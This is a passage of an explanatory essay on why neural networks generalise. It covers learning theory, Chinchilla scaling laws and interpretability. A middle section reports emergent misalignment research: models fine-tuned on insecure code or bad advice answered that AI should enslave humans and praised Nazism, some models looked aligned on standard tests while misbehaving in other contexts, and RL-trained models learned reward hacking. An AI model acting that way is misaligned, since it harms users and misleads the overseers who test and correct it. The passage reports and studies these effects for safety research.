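Suppose one region has a loss of 0.010 and a learning coefficient of 20, while another has a loss of 0.012 and a learning coefficient of 10, both with a multiplicity of 1. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 284 and 212, so the learner selects the second region although it fits less well. With 100,000 examples, they are about 1,230 and 1,315, so the learner selects the first. The switch happens at around 54,500 examples. A model with many parameters can therefore behave like a small one until there is enough data to justify a more complex solution.

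Skalse objects that this doesn't explain why neural networks favour simple functions. The learning coefficient depends on how the model's weights produce its functions, and the theory doesn't guarantee that simple functions get low coefficients. He illustrated this with a 15-parameter model of polynomials that was supposed to favour $x^4$ over simpler functions.

A model with one weight, $a$, shows the problem more directly. Let $f(x) = x^4 + a^2(1-x^4)$, and suppose the only training example is $x = 1$ with the answer 1. Every value of $a$ fits this example. At $a = 0$ the function is $x^4$, and at $a = \pm1$ it is the constant 1. If the true function is $x^4$, the loss over many inputs is proportional to $a^4$ and the learning coefficient is 1/4. If the true function is 1, the loss is proportional to $(a^2-1)^2$ and the coefficient is 1/2. The more complicated function, $x^4$, therefore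 has the lower coefficient, and for a random $a$ between −2 and 2, $a^2$ is ten times as likely to be within 0.01 of 0 as within 0.01 of 1.

Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, replied that people combine two questions when they talk about the puzzle of generalisation. One is how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about its reliance on very large datasets and about how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, which he agrees the theory doesn't yet explain. But he argues that it makes the second question more exact. On average, the error of a network drawn from the Bayesian learner's final probabilities is about

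$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda+\nu}{n}$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the best solution and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, is another quantity from the theory. Researchers would then have to explain why all three are small for neural networks on natural data.

Skalse accepted that this was real progress, but thought that studying which functions a network's weights tend to produce would lead to an answer sooner. He also agreed that low learning coefficients probably go with simple functions in actual neural networks. He and Murfet therefore largely agree about the mathematics, though the link between learning coefficients and simplicity remains an additional assumption. Murfet thinks the theory is mainly valuable for explaining sudden changes during training, like the switch between regions in the example.

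Skalse thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian learning, but another participant in the discussion replied that the difference matters more than many people realise. The participant gave the example of networks that sometimes memorise modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) when they could learn the general rule. If memorising takes up very little volume, a random draw should rarely produce it.

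### Signal and noise during training

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, May 2026) gives gradient descent a larger role. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel but lets it change during training, as it does when a network learns features. Litman and Guo combine the network's outputs on all training examples into one vector and ask in which directions training can move it.

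Suppose two training images are identical but have the labels 1.0 and 1.2. The network has to give both the same output, so training can change the average of the two outputs but not their difference. With the squared loss, the opposite errors also cancel, so the disagreement between the labels cannot affect predictions for any other image. Litman and Guo use "reservoir" for the directions in which training reduces no loss and "signal channel" for the rest. They prove that noise in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. The proof assumes that the outputs vary smoothly with the weights and that the loss is convex in the outputs, but nothing about the data.

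This exact result can't explain why a network that has fitted wrong labels still generalises. Once training has removed the error in some direction, that direction belongs to the signal channel by definition, so fitted noise is no longer in the reservoir. For noise in the signal channel, Litman and Guo rely on the random batches used in training. A real pattern pushes the network in the same direction in every batch, so its effect accumulates much faster than that of random disturbances. After 10,000 steps, consistent pushes move the network 10,000 times as far as one step, while random pushes typically move it only 100 times as far.

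However, a wrong label can return in every pass through the data and push training in the same direction each time, so its effect is not always random. Litman and Guo limit this effect to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the effect of a real pattern, or 1 per cent for 10,000 examples, by assuming that exchanging a couple of training examples hardly changes the relevant gradients. That is a strong assumption, since a network that individual examples hardly affect is already unlikely to memorise them. Some of their results also require each batch to be independent of the earlier training, which is no longer true once examples are reused.

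They also prove that, for squared loss and similar quadratic losses, the change in the network's test outputs is an exact linear function of the change in its training outputs, even if the kernel changes a great deal. In their test, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, and the predicted changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 0.165. But this calculation uses information from the whole course of training, so it doesn't predict the result in advance. The linear relation also holds for random labels, where the test outputs are worthless, so it can't by itself explain why networks generalise on real data.

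Litman and Guo turned the theory into a change to the Adam optimiser. In its simplest form, the rule updates a weight only if

$$\mu^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the weight's average gradient over a batch of $b$ examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient between examples. In a batch of 33, with a variance of 0.25, an average gradient of 0.1 is large enough for an update and an average of 0.05 is not. They compared this approach with AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay:

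| Test | AdamW | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97, steps to 95% accuracy on new examples | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Fine-tuning a small language model with 30% of preferences reversed, final accuracy | 56.6% | 64.1% |

The first test is a standard example of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. On a third task, solving a physical equation from noisy starting data, the new rule needed 2.4 times fewer steps than the best-tuned AdamW. The researchers ran these tests themselves, on small models and on tasks where ordinary training is known to struggle. The results are better evidence for the rule than for the theory behind it, because ignoring gradients on which the examples disagree could help with noisy data regardless of why ordinary networks generalise.

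### What would settle the question

The most direct test would compare gradient descent with random draws on thousands of training images. Guessing cannot do this, but physicists have developed methods for sampling rare states without waiting for them to occur by chance. Pakman and colleagues contrast the poor results of random sampling in one set of experiments with work that uses molecular dynamics, one of these methods. Researchers would have to check that such a sampler visits networks in proportion to their volume, because one that stays close to its starting point or has a bias of its own would not fairly test the volume hypothesis.

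If the hypothesis is right, sampled networks and networks trained by gradient descent should have the same test accuracy when their training losses match, at every width and depth. They should also tend to misclassify the same test images. Comparing their errors is useful because two methods can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. If gradient descent has an advantage that grows with width, as Peleg and Hein found on small training sets, the network's design can't be the whole explanation.

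The same comparison could measure the role of the data. Researchers could randomise a growing share of the labels, or shuffle the pixels within larger and larger blocks of each image, and see how quickly each method gets worse. If destroying one kind of structure removes gradient descent's advantage over random search but destroying another does not, they will have found something in the data that only gradient descent uses. The importance of the training method may well differ between tasks, and a theory of generalisation should be able to predict for which tasks it matters.

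## Do explanations built on image classifiers carry over to language models?

Most experiments on why training finds general solutions used small image datasets. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 goes through the same images many times, so the puzzle is why it doesn't just memorise them. A large language model sees much of its training text only once or a few times, and its loss on new text of the same kind is close to its training loss. For language models, the harder question is why learning to predict text also enables them to do unfamiliar tasks, such as correcting a newly written program.

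### Training in a single pass

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Almost half of the tokens came from a collection of web pages. The training run went through that collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but used only about an eighth of the available program code.

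When a language model trains in a single pass over its data, the loss on each new batch is calculated before the parameters are adjusted, so the training loss measures performance on text the model has not seen. The generalisation gap, the difference between training and test loss, is therefore small almost by construction. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the test loss for this reason, though the estimate isn't exact, because the run repeated some sources and web pages often contain copied text.

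Single-pass training would also change the result of the 2016 random-label experiment, in which the classifiers were trained on the same examples repeatedly. A language model trained on each random token only once could not memorise it before the loss was calculated, so the training loss would stay at the level of guessing. A low training loss is therefore evidence of generalisation in a single pass, but may not be after a hundred passes.

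### The scaling law term by term

To find the best size of model for a given amount of computation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term, $E$, is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because most sentences can continue in several ways. The second term is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with only $N$ parameters. The third is the extra loss from training that transformer for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

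The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, they give

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

The loss uses natural logarithms, so 1.94 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in seven. A portion of that loss, 1.69, does not fall with scale. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would take about 100 times the computation, and its predicted loss is 1.81.

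The constant $E$ also implies that Chinchilla could not have memorised all of its training text. $E$ is 1.69 nats, or about 2.4 bits, per token, so 1.4 trillion tokens contain over 3 trillion bits that even a perfect predictor could not guess. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters hold only about 1.1 trillion bits, at 16 bits each. The model may still have memorised many individual passages.

### A correction to the constants

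Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and repeated the fit. Their constants were clearly different. The two versions give the following predictions for Chinchilla:

| | Does not fall with scale | Due to limited size | Due to limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
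| Corrected constants | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The totals hardly differ, but the corrected constants leave about a third less room for improvement through scale.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The published value of $\beta$ was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which the original researchers confirmed. The early stop also explains why one exponent had an implausibly narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently found an interval more than forty times as wide.

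The correction did not change the main practical advice from Hoffmann and colleagues, which was to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Two other methods in their study had supported this advice, and the corrected formula agrees with those methods on a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The uncorrected formula gives a ratio of about 70.

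### Where the exponents come from

Hoffmann and colleagues had some theoretical reason to expect exponents near one half. For two-layer networks, the error from limited size should shrink as $N^{-1/2}$, and the error from a limited number of training steps can shrink no faster than $D^{-1/2}$. The fitted exponents are well below one half, both before and after the correction.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that the exponents reflect how often text calls for different pieces of knowledge. Suppose the $k$-th most common piece is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and networks learn the common pieces first. After a network has learned $n$ pieces, the total frequency of the remaining ones is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If $n$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this gives the second term of the scaling law. If a network also has to meet a piece a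 fixed number of times to learn it, $D$ tokens are enough for about $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ pieces. The loss from limited data should then shrink with the exponent

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

With the published $\alpha$ of 0.34, this predicts a $\beta$ of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. But the corrected $\alpha$ of 0.348 predicts a $\beta$ of 0.26, and the corrected $\beta$ is 0.366. The standard error on each exponent is about 0.02, so this simple version of the theory clearly fails to predict $\beta$. A more flexible version could drop the assumption that $n$ is proportional to the number of parameters, but it would then predict less.

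If frequencies in the text determine the exponents, researchers should be able to estimate the exponents from a dataset before training a model, but no theory yet lets them do this reliably. The constants do seem to depend on the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, another collection of web text, and found an $E$ of about 1.87 and exponents of 0.353. That fit forced the two exponents to be equal, so it is weak evidence about either one.

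Even extrapolating from small models to large ones has limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues fits the paper's full set of training runs well. But when the researchers fitted it only to runs that used less computation, its predictions for larger runs got worse as the difference in computation increased.

### What the loss leaves out

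Loss averaged over all tokens can hide large changes in ability. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question depends on one token in 10,000, and a smaller model gives that token a probability of 5 per cent while a larger one gives it 95 per cent. The loss on that token falls by about 2.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0003. That is too small to see in the loss curve, even though a user would notice that the larger model can answer the question.

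When an ability appears can also depend on how many steps it takes. If a calculation has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it finishes about 11 per cent of such calculations correctly. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 90. A gradual improvement in single steps can therefore look like a sudden new skill. This arithmetic helps explain sudden jumps, but it can help predict them only if we already know which steps the task requires and how quickly the model will improve at each.

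Chinchilla improved unevenly on Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters that used the same amount of computation. Its loss was 16 per cent lower than Gopher's on old books, but only 3 per cent lower on mathematics exercises, where a third model, Jurassic-1, did better than both. Chinchilla also scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, over 7 points more than the previous best. The scaling law predicted that Chinchilla would have a lower loss than Gopher, but no one could calculate the MMLU score from it.

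The formula also assumes that new text comes from the same mixture as the training text, so it does not cover distribution shift. Yet the most surprising behaviour of language models often appears after further training on a narrow task.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version.

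Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer consisting only of code with an undisclosed security flaw. On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, so it had generalised well in the ordinary sense.

The researchers then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or recommended violence. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

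Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, so the programming format alone was not responsible. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either. In the most informative control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

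The effect does not require code. The researchers asked a model with "evil" instructions to continue lists of numbers, then removed the instructions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of the resulting lists. The lists contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers most often when the questions had the same format as the lists. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also causes broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice causes slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice.

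The old puzzle of overparameterised networks also arises in fine-tuning. With billions of parameters and only 6,000 examples, a model could fit the data by becoming harmful in general or by learning to write bad code and changing nothing else. Both solutions have a low training loss, so an inductive bias must favour one of them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach other solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere.

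### Competing explanations

One early idea was that narrow fine-tuning simply undoes a model's safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of that training. But Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, trained only to predict text, which had no safety training to lose. It gave misaligned answers at an even higher rate than the corresponding assistant model. The comparison is imperfect because the base model answered everything in code and the researchers had to place their questions inside a programming task. An answer that makes a web page display "join my cult" could count as insecure code or as misalignment.

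A more popular explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters from their training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a malicious one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active on unrelated questions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this idea by intervening in the model. It identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated harmful datasets. Removing the activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding activity along them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.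 These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, although adding enough of any harmful pattern might make a model misbehave. Removing the same directions from the gradient of the weights had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 26.6 per cent.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal activity for each test prompt was from its average activity for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.07 before fine-tuning and −0.73 after, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different.

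They also rewrote the fine-tuning data in another format while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into program functions. On average, this roughly halved the misalignment. They then compared the main direction of change inside the fine-tuned models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.77 between medical and financial advice, and −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its answers more harmful.

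These findings count against a single "evil" direction that researchers could find once and remove from every model. They do not strictly contradict the shared persona subspace, because two directions at right angles can lie in the same subspace. The correlation of −0.73 is also not quite as strong as it sounds, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the random variation, and reported the layer with the best result. The distance ranks prompts by how much fine-tuning will affect them, but it does not explain why the effect is malice and not, say, carelessness.

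### How robust the effect is

Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is a single stable phenomenon. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once when given a few well-behaved examples, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in those examples. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

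The basic result has been replicated, although not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, with increases of 13.4 percentage points on a test of alignment and 23.1 points on a test of deception. It also cites a study in which insecure code caused no misalignment in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

A low rate of misaligned answers to standard questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data often only look aligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed the standard tests at every proportion of insecure code, but when an instruction placed the same questions in a programming context, the misalignment reappeared and increased with the proportion of insecure code. This is a failure under distribution shift, and it could occur even if a model could not recognise that it was being tested. Dilution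 with harmless data may therefore not be the easy remedy suggested by a finding that Betley and colleagues cite, that at least 75 per cent of the fine-tuning examples must contain insecure code to cause the effect.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The model may learn reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Li and colleagues list this among the kinds of training that have caused emergent misalignment, and cite 2025 experiments by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks in those experiments also became misaligned elsewhere. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this wider misalignment, though they still learned to cheat. That result closely resembles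 the control in which the user asked for insecure code, and supports the view that the apparent meaning of an action affects how it generalises.

Reinforcement learning makes prediction harder. An engineer can inspect 6,000 written examples before fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues could calculate distances from them. In reinforcement learning, the attempts that shape the model do not exist until training begins, so their method would have to run alongside training. They tested it only on written examples, so whether it would work there is an open question.

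### Whether existing theories already apply

Wilson writes that PAC-Bayes and countable hypothesis bounds are consistent with language models and even with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The bounds for models such as LLaMA 2 support him on average loss. But being consistent with a scaling law is much weaker than predicting one. A bound that allows a loss of 1.94 would usually also allow 1.90 or 1.97, and many different scaling exponents. Single-pass training also makes a small generalisation gap unsurprising, so there is less for a bound on that gap to explain in language models than there was in image classifiers.

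For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, even a perfect generalisation bound would cover only new programming requests like those in the training data. It could guarantee that the model will keep writing insecure code, but it would not cover a question about ruling the world, because that comes from a different distribution.

Theories of training may have more to offer. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which astronomers used before anyone could derive them, and theory can already help engineers train larger models, as μP shows. The neural tangent kernel describes how a correction on one input changes the output on another, and the distance measured by Li and colleagues may be a rough substitute for it. If fine-tuning changes a language model almost linearly, as some evidence suggests, a kernel might predict how far the effects of fine-tuning on a narrow dataset will spread. So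 far the distance only resembles the kernel, and nobody has derived the −0.73 from a kernel.

A preference for simple solutions could also explain why misalignment spreads, since "be harmful" is a shorter rule than "be harmful only when writing code". Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment was easier to produce than narrow misalignment. Yet the models in *Conditional misalignment* learned something close to the longer rule once their training data included enough harmless examples. A theory that predicts which rule a model will learn would need to measure simplicity in terms of the concepts the model already has, which depend on its earlier training. Betley and colleagues discovered the spread of misalignment by accident, and report that it surprised researchers in the field.

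## Can the inside of a large transformer be read?

If researchers could read what a model had learned, they would not have to discover effects like emergent misalignment by accident. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's computations from its parameters and internal activity. Researchers have done this almost completely for a few tiny transformers but only partly for large ones, and they disagree about how much more of a large model's computation anyone could recover.

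### A transformer that adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. They trained the network, with weight decay, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right but hardly any of the others. Its accuracy on the other sums climbed only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, eventually reaching nearly 100 per cent, a delayed generalisation called grokking.

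The network adds by turning numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which points to the same place as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network uses several clocks with 113 positions, each running at a different speed $k$. With $w = 2\pi k/113$, it represents a number $a$ by $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, and combines two numbers with the school formula

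$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each term has its maximum, 1, at the correct answer. One clock is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. The network in the main experiment used the speeds 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, the correct answer would score 5, and an answer that is off by 8 would score only 1.40:

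| Speed | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and checked that the network relied on them. Removing the waves at the five speeds ruined its answers, while removing other waves from its output slightly improved them.

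The formula describes what this network computes and explains why it gets new sums right, since the trigonometric identity holds for every pair of numbers, including the 70 per cent that were not in the training set. Explaining generalisation also requires knowing why training led to the formula when a memorised table fitted the training sums equally well. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the waves and without them, and found that the circuit had been growing for thousands of passes before test accuracy rose. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers.

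Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a reason in 2023. A memorised table needs larger weights for every additional training sum, but the clocks need the same weights however many sums there are, so with enough data weight decay favours the clocks. They predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough set of sums, and it did.

The example comes closer than any other in this field to explaining both how a network works and why it generalises. But the explanation depends on weight decay, and Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers generalised without it. It also leaves open why gradient descent finds the clock algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same sums.

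### Why larger models resist the same treatment

Nanda and colleagues could list every possible input, knew the correct answer to each, and could recognise a formula from school trigonometry in the weights. A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could list and does thousands of tasks, and for most of them nobody can write down an algorithm to look for.

Researchers would like to break a large model into parts that they can understand separately. The obvious parts are neurons, which in a transformer usually means the hidden units of the small network that follows attention in each layer. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, from the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) scored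 the neurons of a one-layer language model for how well a person could interpret them, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

The superposition hypothesis explains this as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons. Under the hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, and the extra features fit because the directions do not all have to be at right angles. Two neurons can hold three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero.

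| Features present | Activity of the two neurons | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present and at half strength when two are present, but all three together cancel out. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any feature have more than one, so the network loses little. But anyone who studies the first neuron alone will find that A raises its activation and that B and C both lower it, though B and C may have nothing in common. Thousands of neurons allow far more directions that are nearly at right angles.

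### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need to find the directions, and since 2023 they have mostly used sparse autoencoders for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

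They recorded the list of numbers $x$ that the model passes between layers at its midpoint. For each feature $i$, the autoencoder computes an activity

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\ w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

and then rebuilds $x$ by adding up the features' directions $d_i$ in proportion to their activities:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all the $w_i$, $d_i$ and biases to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

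The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features. In the example with two neurons, activities of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the point (1, 0) exactly. Activities of 3, 2 and 2 do too, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. The second term favours the simpler description, since its penalty is $\lambda$ instead of $7\lambda$.

The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many of the 34 million were easy to recognise. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to brain science or security flaws in code.

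Templeton and colleagues checked such labels in two ways. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate whether the concept was present when the feature was active, and it nearly always was when the activity was strong. They also held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, which made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention is the better evidence, because a feature can accompany a concept without affecting the output. It was much harder to check the reverse, that a feature is active whenever its concept appears.

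The dictionaries were also incomplete, leaving up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activity unexplained. In the largest one, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so it had roughly 12 million working features. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a version rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. This worsened the model's performance, raising its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who helped to found the field, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

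### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how one leads to another. In two 2025 papers, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced these connections with attribution graphs.

The researchers first trained a substitute for the small networks that follow attention, built from sparse features that can write to all later layers. They then ran one prompt through the model, kept the attention weights from that run fixed, and added a correction wherever the substitute's output differed from the original. With everything else fixed, the effect of one feature on another is its activity times the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 3. If the corrections contribute another 2 and nothing else does, 40 per cent of the input to the "Austin" feature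 is unexplained. Finally, the researchers removed weak connections and grouped similar features to produce a graph that a person could read.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". So the model used an intermediate step that it had not written down.

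The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller model, the uncorrected substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Each graph covers a single prompt and does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because it takes the attention weights as given.

### Negative results and a change of aims

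Sparse autoencoders have often done worse than much simpler methods in practical tests. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary on the field, cites AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in a model and using them to steer its output, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect prompts with harmful intent. A linear classifier trained directly on the model's activity did better than one that used a few autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

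Another problem is that autoencoders can produce plausible features even from a transformer that has learned nothing. When researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, the usual overall scores were often not enough to distinguish the results from those for trained models. Some of the structure autoencoders find may therefore come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned to compute.

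After such results, Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of the team described turning to specific safety problems on which they could measure progress. Anthropic's team, whose main aim had been to understand models fully, made a similar change a year later. One reason, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers can learn less from reading it. The team now concentrates on work likely to help within about 18 months, such as monitoring internal activity for misaligned intentions and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

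An interpretability method can serve a specific purpose without a full explanation of the network, just as a doctor can diagnose a fever with a thermometer without knowing much about the immune system. However, a detector for one kind of harmful intent gives no warning about a kind that nobody thought to look for. This is the main reason some researchers still want to understand the whole network.

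### Cammarata's case for neurons

On 15 October 2026, two months before Lindsey's post, Nick Cammarata argued that the idea of superposition, which he had helped to establish, was mostly a mistake. He and Olah had found the circuit that first suggested it in 2019. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He claims that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

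He first returned to the cat and car neuron and asked what single thing it might detect. After a few seconds, he decided that it responds to V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The neuron still can't tell a cat from a car, so later layers need other neurons for that. But the grouping is no longer arbitrary, and a person can remember it.

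Cammarata also went back to the original circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. He now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron learns to detect new features that branch off from those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it combined unrelated things.

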